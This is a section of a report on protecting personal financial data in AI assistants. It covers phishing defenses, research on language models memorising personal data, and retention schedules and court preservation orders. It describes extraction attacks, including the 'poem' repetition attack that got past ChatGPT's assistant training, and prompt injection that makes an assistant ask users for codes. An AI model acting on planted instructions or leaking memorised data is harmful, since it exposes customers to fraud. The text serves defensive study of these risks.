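The evidence from older security rules is discouraging. Some banks used to show each customer a personal image on the sign-in page and told customers not to enter a password if it was missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues removed the image in a laboratory test (*The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, 2007), and 23 of the 25 participants who used their own accounts still typed their passwords. Netcraft now describes these images as deprecated.

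The never-ask rule should work somewhat better, since a request for a password is easier to notice than a missing picture. But people also hand over codes when asked. In *Mind Your SMSes*, Siadati, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) tricked half of their participants into forwarding a verification code sent in Google's standard text message. When they reworded that message, the success rate of the most effective trick fell to 8%.

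That result suggests putting the rule in the text message that delivers the code. A customer on a scammer's website won't see the warnings in the bank's app but will still get the bank's text. The message could read, "Never share this code or type it into a chat. No one at the bank will ask for it." Like an approval screen in the bank's app, it should also name the action the code authorizes.

The 502-person trial supports the same approach. Many participants noticed that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and some gave false names or vague answers, but this general caution didn't stop most of them from answering. A specific instruction at the moment of the request might do more, as it did for the ten students whose behavior changed when a panel highlighted sensitive details before they pressed send.

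Even an 8% success rate is too high for a bank with millions of customers, so the rule can't be the only defense.

### Technical defenses

#### Verified links

As with account linking, a button is safer than an address the model writes. The operator's software can store each institution's correct address and use it for the button's link when a user asks where to log in. A bank's own assistant needs only a few stored addresses and can block every other link.

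A general assistant has to cover thousands of institutions. Its table can start with the websites that federal regulators list for insured banks and credit unions. If an institution isn't in the table, the assistant should tell the user to look on the back of a card or on a statement, and shouldn't guess.

The software must compare the whole address, not just look for the bank's name in it, because scammers put real names in false addresses. It also can't rely on the domain's reputation, since the false Wells Fargo page was on a Google domain, which most filters would treat as safe.

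A bank can also ask popular models for its login address and register the false domains they give most often. Netcraft, which sells monitoring and takedown services, rightly argues that registering every false domain is impractical because models will keep inventing new ones. But Unit 42 found that models repeat the same false domains, which suggests that registering a few could remove much of the risk.

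#### Sign-in methods tied to the real site

A passkey lets a customer sign in without a password that someone could steal. It works roughly like this:

1. During setup, the customer's device creates two linked keys for the bank's web address. It keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one.
2. When the customer signs in, the bank sends a random challenge.
3. The browser checks that the page's address matches the passkey. If it does, the customer unlocks the device and the device signs the challenge with the private key.
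4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

On a fake page the addresses don't match, so the device won't sign, even if the customer is convinced the page is real. The customer also has nothing to type into a chat. A one-time code doesn't have this protection, because a scammer who obtains it can use it on the real site until it expires.

Passkeys lose much of their value if the bank still accepts a password and a texted code instead, because a scammer can ask for those. The bank should make account recovery at least as strict as signing in. Passkeys also don't stop an attacker from using prompt injection to misuse an assistant after the customer has signed in.

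#### Blocking requests before the user sees them

The operator can check each reply for credential requests before displaying it. This is easier than finding credentials in users' messages, since a genuine assistant never has a good reason to ask for them and a false alarm does little harm. The software can replace a flagged sentence with fixed text, such as "You don't need to enter a password here."

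The check has to be based on meaning, because "Never tell anyone your PIN" and "Tell me your PIN" share most of their words. It should also catch indirect requests, such as asking the user to paste a text message the bank just sent, and should work in every language the assistant uses. A small language model can probably do this well. Its input should be only the draft reply and the last few turns, not the emails or web pages the assistant has read, so that planted instructions are less likely to reach it.

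Many assistants display replies word by word as the model writes them, so the software has to hold back each sentence until the check is finished. Otherwise, the user may read a request for credentials before it is removed. The software should also record what the assistant had read before each blocked request, because a sudden run of blocked requests may be the first sign that someone has planted a prompt injection.

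## Whether models memorise personal data from conversations

An identifier that gets past the filters stays in the transcript, but a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. Chatting alone therefore can't make the model reveal the identifier to a stranger, which many people fear. The copies in the context window and in saved memory are tied to one user's account. The model can reveal a Social Security number to someone else from its weights only if a company uses the conversation to train it further.

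### Which conversations enter training

Companies usually train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples, such as good replies to users' questions. Conversations are an obvious source of fine-tuning examples, but companies can also use them in pretraining.

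OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to Nezhad and colleagues. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company may train on consumer chats if the user allows it, if its systems flag them for safety review, or if the user submits them as feedback. It doesn't specify at which stage of training. Anthropic separates the chats from the user's ID before using them, but this doesn't remove names or numbers in the text. A bank can also train a model on its own transcripts, as Capital One did with Eno.

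The training stage determines what the model learns to produce. In pretraining, the model learns to predict all of the text, including any numbers. When a company fine-tunes an assistant, the model usually learns to predict only the assistant's replies, and the user's messages serve as input. If a user typed a Social Security number, the model then learns to produce it only if the assistant repeated it.

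### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard measure for canaries is exposure, which Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Secret Sharer*. The researchers plant a random secret in the training data, train the model, and calculate how likely the model considers every possible secret of the same form. They then rank the secrets from most to least likely:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

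A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure in bits |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary's rank is random and its exposure is typically about 1.

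Even a canary with the maximum exposure may not appear in ordinary use. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, the planted number 281265017 ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number. But after the words "The random number is", the most likely next digit was 0, not 2. To extract the planted number, an attacker would have to supply its first few digits or search through many possible continuations.

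Extraction attacks test whether someone can get personal data out of a model. The attacker sends the model prompts and looks for training text in the output, either collecting whatever appears or trying to recover a particular person's details. Many of these attacks need the probability of each token, which chat apps don't normally show. A successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out. A correct answer can also be a guess, since many email addresses combine the owner's name with a common domain. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore proposes a test that controls for such clues in the prompt. Researchers can also try the same attack on a model that never saw the data.

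A membership test checks whether a particular record was in the training data, typically by measuring whether the model predicts the record unusually well. An attacker must already have the record to run the test, so it doesn't reveal a Social Security number, but it could reveal that someone had used a debt counselor's chatbot. These tests often fail on large language models, according to Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*.

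### Early extraction studies

Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a Social Security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a tiny model on the combined text. When they typed the sentence up to the number's first three digits, the model completed the rest. They also extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

*The Secret Sharer* found little memorisation in Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests the ends of sentences in emails. The researchers planted canaries, which are made-up phrases used to test for memorisation, among the billions of word sequences used to train the model. Canaries that appeared only once or a few times showed no sign of being memorised. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. At that exposure, an attacker using the model to find a nine-digit number would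 still need about a million guesses.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered individual training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Lukas and colleagues extracted personal data from models fine-tuned on documents rich in it, and found that repeated details leaked more. The same year, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, it began to output training text instead. This showed that a production assistant could reveal memorised text, but the researchers confirmed the matches against text from the web, not users' chats.

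### Personal data planted in pretraining

The most controlled evidence on pretraining comes from *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They planted made-up biographies and other texts in the training data up to 256 times each. When a biography appeared 16 times, the larger model filled in missing personal details with nearly 100% accuracy if an attacker already knew most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower if the attacker knew only the name.

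That model was trained on 100 billion tokens. When Wei and colleagues put the same number of copies into 500 billion tokens, the model memorised them less well. The 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised texts from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run.

Commercial models train on far more text than this. Meta's Llama 3 used about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the smaller collection, so 16 copies of a number would make up a much smaller share of the text. But leading models also have far more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. These results alone are not enough to work out the net effect for a current commercial model.

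Wei and colleagues also planted chat logs under random usernames. Given a short description of a person, the 8-billion-parameter model picked that person's username from ten options 34% of the time at best, for chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for random guessing. So a model can sometimes connect a user with facts that the chat only implied. The model did little better than chance in the opposite direction, from username to description.

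### Fine-tuning on conversations

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied a case closer to a company training on its users' chats. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and used a language model to extend them into longer conversations. The invented users in these conversations gave personal details for tasks such as editing an email to a doctor, and the assistant's replies also contained those details.

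They then fine-tuned several models and tried to recover the details. For the medical conversations, the table gives the share of attempts in which the attacker's top 50 guesses included the right answer, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | What the attacker knows | Email address | City | Date of birth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Name only | 7.9% → 15.9% | 11.1% → 15.7% | 0% → 0.2% |
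| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | The conversation with personal data removed | 9.0% → 20.8% | 8.0% → 22.6% | 0% → 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Name only | 5.5% → 13.2% | 2.9% → 8.1% | Not tested |

The "before" figures count lucky guesses, because those models hadn't been trained on the invented users' data. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the success rate for email addresses, but dates of birth hardly leaked. Like a date of birth, a Social Security number can't be guessed from its owner's name, and it has far more possible values. Some of the legal conversations included Social Security numbers, but Furukawa and Oprea didn't report trying to recover them.

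Other experiments found much higher rates. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a model trained on each synthetic record three times reproduced the email address, phone number and account ID together for 77% of the records. The prompts repeated the exact requests used in training, which a real attacker would rarely have. Even so, three repetitions can evidently be enough for a model to memorise an account ID.

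Besides writing replies, some customer service bots fill in fields, such as a restaurant's name and the time of a booking, which other software uses to carry out the request. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 8,438 conversations about subjects such as hotels and taxis, then tried to extract the contents of these fields. With no prior information, up to 67% of the individual values they extracted and 26% of the complete sets of fields were in the training data. When they already had part of a set, these figures rose to 100% and over 70% at best.

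Those percentages measure how often the attacker's output was right, not how much of the training data leaked. The dataset contained only 4,510 different values, so many correct answers were probably popular restaurants and common times. But if a bank's bot has a field for account numbers, training would teach the model to produce them. The bank can avoid this by replacing the account numbers with a placeholder before training.

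### Numbers in the message and numbers in the reply

Whether a model can copy a number from the user's message makes a surprisingly large difference to how much it memorises. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, on about 10,000 bank customers' questions. They added 64 canaries, which are records planted to test memorisation, each with a customer's name and a four-digit reference number. The assistant's reply always contained the reference number. The maximum possible exposure, a measure of memorisation, was 13.3.

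When the customer's message also contained the number, the model learned to copy it and memorised almost nothing. Median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When "[redacted]" replaced the number in the message, the model could not copy it and had to learn which number went with which customer. Median exposure then reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

Careless redaction could therefore make memorisation more likely. Suppose the homeowner types a Social Security number and the assistant repeats it "to confirm". If the operator's filter removes the number from the homeowner's message but misses it in the reply, perhaps because the reply spaces the digits differently, the training example resembles the "[redacted]" condition. Before training, the operator should check the assistant's replies at least as carefully as the user's messages, and drop any conversation in which a reply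 still contains an identifier.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a task bot doesn't memorise a number that appears only in the user's message, because the bot never learns to produce such text. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on data in which personal details appeared only in the input, including 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a patient's or other person's name and checked whether it produced the name.

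The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the researchers supplied the name's first letter, correct answers rose from 25 to 91 but covered only 15 different names both times. In two larger models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, correct answers became slightly less common after fine-tuning. However, on a synthetic set of about 30,000 financial documents, fine-tuning increased leakage of every type of personal data tested. Zhang and colleagues therefore probably overstate their case, but training on a number only as input seems much safer than training the model to produce it.

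### One typed number can become many copies

The number of copies of a text in the training data is one of the best-known influences on whether a model memorises it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a research survey, reports that models seldom memorise text that appears rarely, and that the risk grows faster than the number of copies. The relationship isn't always strong, as in the hospital summaries, where the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it.

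A number the user typed once may appear in the training data many times. If a company turns each reply into a separate training example that includes the conversation up to that point, a number in the first message of a ten-turn chat appears in ten examples. With five passes over the data, the model processes the number 50 times. Zhang and colleagues identify this repetition as a cause of memorisation in task bots and suggest using each conversation as a single example instead.

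Larger models also usually carry more risk. When Furukawa and Oprea allowed five guesses at an email address, fine-tuning changed the success rate by −0.6 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model, +4.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter one and +13.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. A bank that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand of its own transcripts therefore combines the risks of a large model, a small dataset and probably several passes over that data.

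### Data that becomes extractable later

A model that passes an extraction test can fail the same test after further training. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on text in which each email address appeared exactly once, and tested it at regular intervals with 25,000 prompts. Some addresses that they couldn't extract soon after the model had seen them became extractable later, and in some settings these accounted for up to a third of the memorisation. Adding more people's addresses to the training data also increased extraction of the other addresses, by up to about 7.5 times.

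Some addresses became extractable late, mainly because later training text overlapped with them. For example, training on other people named John could make an earlier John's address extractable. When the researchers removed the later text that shared names with 177 of these addresses and repeated the training, all but 10 stopped being extractable. The effect is probably weaker for Social Security numbers, because random digits don't share parts in this way.

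An attacker who can fine-tune a model can recover personal data it has partly forgotten. In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues taught six small models the email addresses of people in the Enron emails, then trained the models on other text until they had partly forgotten the addresses. Next, the researchers had each model guess some addresses and fine-tuned it on those guesses. This raised the share of addresses they could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points. For one GPT-2 model, the share rose from 42% to 63%, while a version that had never seen the addresses stayed at 13%.

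Li and colleagues' attack recovered much less when they paired names with random answers, which more closely resemble identity numbers. It also achieved almost nothing after they used an unlearning method, which trains the model not to produce chosen data. An operator that lets customers fine-tune its model should still repeat its privacy tests afterwards, because fine-tuning changes the model that was originally tested.

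### What reduces memorisation

#### Removing duplicates and identifiers

Deduplication, or removing repeated text before training, is an inexpensive and effective way to reduce memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes a study in which models trained on the original data produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. But ordinary deduplication looks for matching passages, so it can miss an account number that appears in many different conversations. The operator would have to search for repeated identifiers separately.

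Filtering identifiers out of the training data is a more direct approach, but it can make the model less useful. When Furukawa and Oprea used Presidio to replace personal data with placeholders before fine-tuning, the models began writing placeholders where users needed real details. For requests that needed such details, the share of replies with no stray placeholders fell from 100% to 64% in the medical conversations and 85% in the legal ones. Replacing identifiers with made-up ones in the same format might avoid this. Presidio also missed nearly half the locations.

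#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect the finished model. At each step of training, the software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. For any outcome, such as the model producing a particular number in reply to a particular prompt, the guarantee is:

P(outcome if the example was in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome if it wasn't) + δ

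Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection but require more noise. Szep and colleagues used an ε between 2 and 8 and a δ of 0.00001. Suppose a model that never saw a particular Social Security number has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. With an ε of 8, training on one example containing the number could multiply that chance by at most e^ε, or about 3,000, and add at most δ, for a total of about 1.3 in 100,000. If the number appears in ten examples, the guarantee is far weaker, so an operator should apply the guarantee to all of a user's conversations together.

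Carlini and colleagues found that only differential privacy eliminated memorisation completely, but it made the model somewhat worse. In Szep and colleagues' hospital experiment, differential privacy cut the number of times the model produced any name from the data by over 60%, more than the other methods they tried. However, training was unstable, results varied a lot between runs, and the models sometimes produced repetitive text.

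#### Blocking memorised text in replies

A company can also leave the memorised data in the weights and try to stop the model from revealing it. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training data, even when a user asks. This should stop most casual attempts to extract it, but the "poem" attack got past ChatGPT's training to behave like an assistant.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* tests a method that changes a model's internal activity when the model seems to be reproducing training data. At its strongest setting, the method cut extraction of complete records from 77% to 1%, but accuracy on the model's ordinary task fell from 61% to 22%. A gentler version kept accuracy at 47%, but 35% of the records could still be extracted.

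### Lee Luda and stored conversations

The best-known case of a chatbot repeating private chats is Lee Luda, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched in December 2020. The company had built it from people's messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Nezhad and colleagues recount that users soon alleged that the chatbot was revealing personal details from those messages, including addresses and bank accounts. Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks, and South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021.

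The regulator found that the chatbot Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million real KakaoTalk sentences. Although it is often cited as an example of memorisation, it could therefore reveal an address by displaying a stored message, without having memorised anything in its weights. In 2023, private conversations with Google's Bard appeared in search results because of a feature for sharing conversations, which was also outside the model. An operator worried about chats resurfacing should therefore check what its software can retrieve and publish before considering what the model has memorised.

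### How much risk one typed number carries

None of the studies above shows a production assistant reproducing an identifier that a user had typed into a chat. The "poem" attack comes closest, but it recovered web text, which may appear on many pages. Most of the high leak rates involve data that researchers planted repeatedly, prompts that few attackers could write, or partly guessable email addresses.

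The risk that a model will leak a Social Security number typed once into a general assistant is probably very low. For that to happen, the company has to train on the conversation, its filter has to miss the number, and the model has to memorise it from a few copies among trillions of tokens. An attacker then has to find a prompt that makes the model output the number, and recognise it as real. The risk isn't zero, because researchers have mostly tested models much smaller than today's leading ones, and better attacks may extract data that current ones miss. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare failure could affect some people.

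A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own transcripts has more reason to worry about memorisation, but it can measure the risk. Before training, it can plant made-up account numbers, called canaries, where real ones appear in conversations, some once and others four or 16 times. Some canaries should appear only in the assistant's reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the result can depend heavily on the other canaries in the data. For canaries that appeared four times, median exposure was 3.4 when all the others also appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the data included canaries with more copies. The bank should therefore also run a test in which every canary appears only once, which is closest to the case of a customer who mentions an account number a single time.

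## Setting how long conversations and memories are kept

Filters miss some identifiers, so an operator should assume that its stored conversations contain a few. The longer it keeps each copy, the more likely those identifiers are to leak, turn up in a lawsuit or enter a training set. A retention schedule lists every place where the operator stores users' data and sets a deadline for deleting it.

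### Writing the schedule

1. Find the stores. Type a made-up account number into a test conversation, then search every database, log and file for it the next day. This can reveal copies that nobody had listed.
2. Write down what each store is for. If nobody can name a purpose, stop filling it.
3. Set a period that fits the purpose, and say what starts the clock. "Thirty days" could run from the message, from its last use or from the user's request to delete it.
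4. Name one person who is responsible for the store.
5. Decide what will prove that deletion worked. A setting that reads "delete after 30 days" isn't proof, but a search that finds nothing older than 30 days is.

For a budgeting assistant whose operator isn't a bank or broker, the result might look like this. The periods are judgments, not legal requirements.

| Store | Purpose | Period | Owner | Proof of deletion |
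| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat history | Lets the user continue a conversation | 12 months after the last message, or when the user deletes it | Product manager | Search for a deleted test chat |
| Error logs and support tickets | Tracing faults | 30 days | Engineering lead | Weekly count of older entries |
| Model provider's logs | Provider's checks for abuse | 0 to 30 days, by contract | Vendor manager | Contract and a dated record of the account setting |
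| Saved memory | Personalising later chats | 12 months after the user last confirmed it | Product manager | Search of the memory store, and a new chat that can't recall the fact |
| Linked-account data | Answering questions about spending | 30 days after disconnection, or after 90 days without use | Data engineer | Aggregator rejects the old access token; no rows remain |
| Uploads | Copying figures from a document | 24 hours | Data engineer | Search for the file, its preview and its extracted text |
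| Training sets | Improving the model | 12 months | Machine learning lead | Comparison with the list of deleted chats |
| Backups | Recovering from a failure | 35 days | Infrastructure lead | Oldest backup is under 35 days old |

The federal disposal rule allows two years after the last use, which is far longer than most of these stores need.

Deletion and backup periods also add up. If the operator takes up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat from its live database, and a backup made on the last of those days is kept for another 35, the chat can remain stored for 65 days. Restoring a backup can also bring deleted chats back, so the operator needs a separate list of their IDs to delete them again after a restore.

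### Consumer terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) and *How long do you store my data?* (Anthropic). They can keep a chat for years if the user never deletes it.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat the user deletes | Erased within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep it for legal or security reasons | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions |
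| Chat the user allows in training | Follows the user's training setting | De-identified copy for up to 5 years |
| Chat flagged as breaking the rules | May stay longer | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety system's scores |
| Conversations in the finance section | Follow the user's training setting | Not used for training |
| Bank data after disconnection | Erased within 30 days by OpenAI and Plaid | Claude can no longer see it |

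Anthropic introduced the five-year period in 2025, when it began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies the period to new and resumed chats. If the homeowner allows training and then reopens an old refinancing chat, a Social Security number shared before the change may come under the longer period. If the homeowner later deletes the chat, Anthropic promises not to use it in future training. That isn't quite a promise to erase the de-identified copy, which may still contain the Social Security number even though it no longer carries the user's ID.

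Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button has a similar effect. Anthropic then stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. A homeowner who rates an answer about refinancing may not realise that this also preserves a sensitive number typed ten messages earlier. An operator could instead save only the rated reply, after filtering out sensitive data.

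Anthropic excludes Personal Finance chats from training, but if the same facts appear in an ordinary chat, the user's privacy settings apply. *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026) therefore advises readers to check those settings before pasting a bank statement into an ordinary chat. When Anthropic trains on chats, it excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but it may include text that someone copies into the conversation.

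The two companies also describe disconnection differently. OpenAI gives a deadline for erasing the synced data. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promises that Claude loses access, and refers users to the help article "Use Personal Finance with Claude" for how it keeps the data. Anthropic's *Delete your Claude account* warns that subscribers can't open Personal Finance after a paid plan ends, so they should unlink their banks before then. They can also revoke access through Plaid's website.

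### Business terms

AI providers set different retention terms for a bank that uses their models in its own software than for a consumer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic normally deletes messages and replies within 30 days of receiving or generating them. OpenAI listed the same period for its API logs in June 2025. The bank doesn't have to request deletion, but it still has its own copy, which neither provider's deadline affects.

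Workplace chat products, like consumer ones, keep conversations until someone deletes them. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can set their own retention period, according to the company's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?*. OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default, and Anthropic's 2025 consumer training terms don't apply to its business products.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider normally doesn't store prompts or replies. Switching models can end this arrangement. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be seen only by looking across many requests. Some customers are eligible for an exemption,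 and the rest must turn on retention before using these models.

A bank that upgrades its assistant to Fable could therefore start storing customer conversations for 30 days, even though its schedule lists no such storage. Whoever approves the upgrade should update the schedule first, and check whether the new storage affects any promise the bank has made to customers.

### Saved memory

A saved memory can last longer than the conversation it came from. In ChatGPT, for example, users delete financial memories separately from chats. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle* describes a setting in Claude Tag, one of the company's business products, that deletes inactive sessions but leaves memory in place.

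Anthropic reportedly took a stricter approach in Personal Finance. According to Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank*, Claude isn't supposed to save anything to memory from a chat that draws on linked accounts, or look up that chat in later conversations. Era sells a rival service that does remember, so it has a reason to stress the difference. The drawback of Anthropic's design is that users have to repeat their goals.

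A reasonable compromise is to remember a user's goals but not their figures. "Wants to pay off the car loan first" may be useful for a year, while "has $412 in checking" will be wrong within days and could lead to bad advice. The software should reject any memory that contains an identifier or credential. It should also record which conversation each memory came from, so that it can offer to delete the related memories when a user deletes a chat.

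### One account number, day by day

Suppose a ChatGPT user types a full account number into a question about overdraft fees, and ChatGPT saves it in a financial memory. The user later links a bank, disconnects it and deletes the chat. Under OpenAI's current terms, the copies would last as follows in 2027.

| Date | What happens | Number in the chat | Synced bank data | Number in memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
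| 4 January | User types the number | Stored | None | Stored |
| 11 January | User links the bank | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| 1 March | User disconnects the bank | Stored | Awaiting deletion | Stored |
| 31 March | 30-day deadline passes | Stored | Gone | Stored |
| 1 June | User deletes the chat | Hidden from the user, awaiting deletion | Gone | Stored |
| 1 July | 30-day deadline passes | Gone | Gone | Stored |
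| 1 August | User deletes the memory | Gone | Gone | Removed from the user's memories |

Disconnecting the bank did not remove the typed number, which stayed in the chat for four more months and in memory for five. If the user had asked about spending while the bank was linked, the shop names and amounts in the replies would also have stayed in the chat until the summer. Deleting both the chat and the memory on 4 January would have removed the number from the chat by 3 February.

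Some copies could remain after August. OpenAI may have trained a model on the chat if the user's settings allowed it, and a court order could have required the company to keep a copy. Plaid says it may keep some information after a deletion request where the law permits or requires it.

### Records a firm has to keep

Lenders and brokerages can't simply choose the shortest retention period. Regulation B, a federal fair-lending rule, requires lenders to keep a consumer's credit application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant their decision. SEC rules require brokerages to keep communications about their business for at least three years. Since 2021, the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that failed to keep their staff's business messages.

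These duties depend on what the conversation is about. If a borrower gives a lender's chatbot their income as part of an application, the lender probably has to keep that exchange. A visitor who asks what an adjustable rate is hasn't applied for anything, so a lender that labels conversations by type can delete general questions like this early. A lender that can't tell the two apart will probably keep everything for 25 months.

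Anti-money-laundering rules also require banks to keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. Banks can meet this requirement with their main customer records, so they don't need a second copy of the Social Security number in a chat transcript.

Fraud is a better reason to keep conversations for a while. Regulation E gives customers 60 days from a statement to report an unauthorised transfer, so a transfer at the start of a monthly statement period might be reported 90 days later, and some investigations can take another 90 days. If the bank deleted transcripts after 30 days, it might lose the evidence that a prompt injection had made its assistant ask for a code. Keeping transcripts for six months would cover most such cases.

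When a dispute or investigation requires keeping conversations past their scheduled deletion date, the firm should place a hold on only those conversations and record the reason and a review date. Suspending deletion for everyone would needlessly keep many other customers' identifiers.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can override a retention schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". Days later it refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

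The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. People who deleted a chat that summer therefore could not make OpenAI erase it. If a company had built a budgeting app on OpenAI's API, its customers' conversations could be kept for a lawsuit that did not involve the company. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, and zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve.

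The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains. In October 2025, OpenAI said that the remaining data dated from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The April data probably came from chats still awaiting deletion when the preservation order arrived.

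The publishers separately wanted to read ordinary logs. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a judge upheld orders to hand over a de-identified sample of 20 million. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those, but the court rejected that plan and the company's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Most of the people whose conversations were in the sample presumably had no connection with the case.

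In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also alleged that OpenAI had redacted the sample so heavily that it was unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). As of early November, the court had still not ruled on the main copyright claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

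An operator can't rule out a court order to preserve its logs, but it can reduce the sensitive data the order would cover. For example, it can remove Social Security numbers from conversations before logging them. This removal has to be routine, because deleting data after a lawsuit becomes likely can bring penalties.

### Keeping the record without the identifier

A firm can usually keep a useful record of a conversation without the identifier in it. The simplest method is to replace the number with a label before storage:

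> I owe about $300,000 at 7%. My Social Security number is [Social Security number removed].

The transcript still shows what the customer asked, what the assistant answered and that the customer typed a Social Security number. The bank can attach its internal customer number to show who was speaking.

Investigators sometimes need to find every conversation that mentioned a particular account, for example after a theft. To make this possible, the software can compute a keyed hash, a code derived from the account number and a secret key, and store it beside the label. The same number always produces the same code, so an investigator with the key can compute the code and search for it. Someone who steals only the transcripts can't recover the number by trying every possibility, as they could with an ordinary hash, because they don't have the key.

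Brokerages have a harder problem, since SEC rules require them to store communications so that nobody can alter them, or so that the system records every change. Editing a message after it arrives could break those rules. If the customer's app removes a sensitive number before sending a message, the firm never receives it. For numbers that get through, the firm can keep the original message in a restricted archive, encrypted with a key used only for that message, and give staff a redacted copy for daily work. When the required retention period ends, the firm destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups, as long as the backups don't also contain the key.

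### When stored chats get out

Several companies have exposed stored chats, usually without anyone attacking the model. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug may also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of a card, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. Deleting a conversation from the visible history wouldn't necessarily have removed it from logs like these, so the retention schedule needs a separate row for logs.

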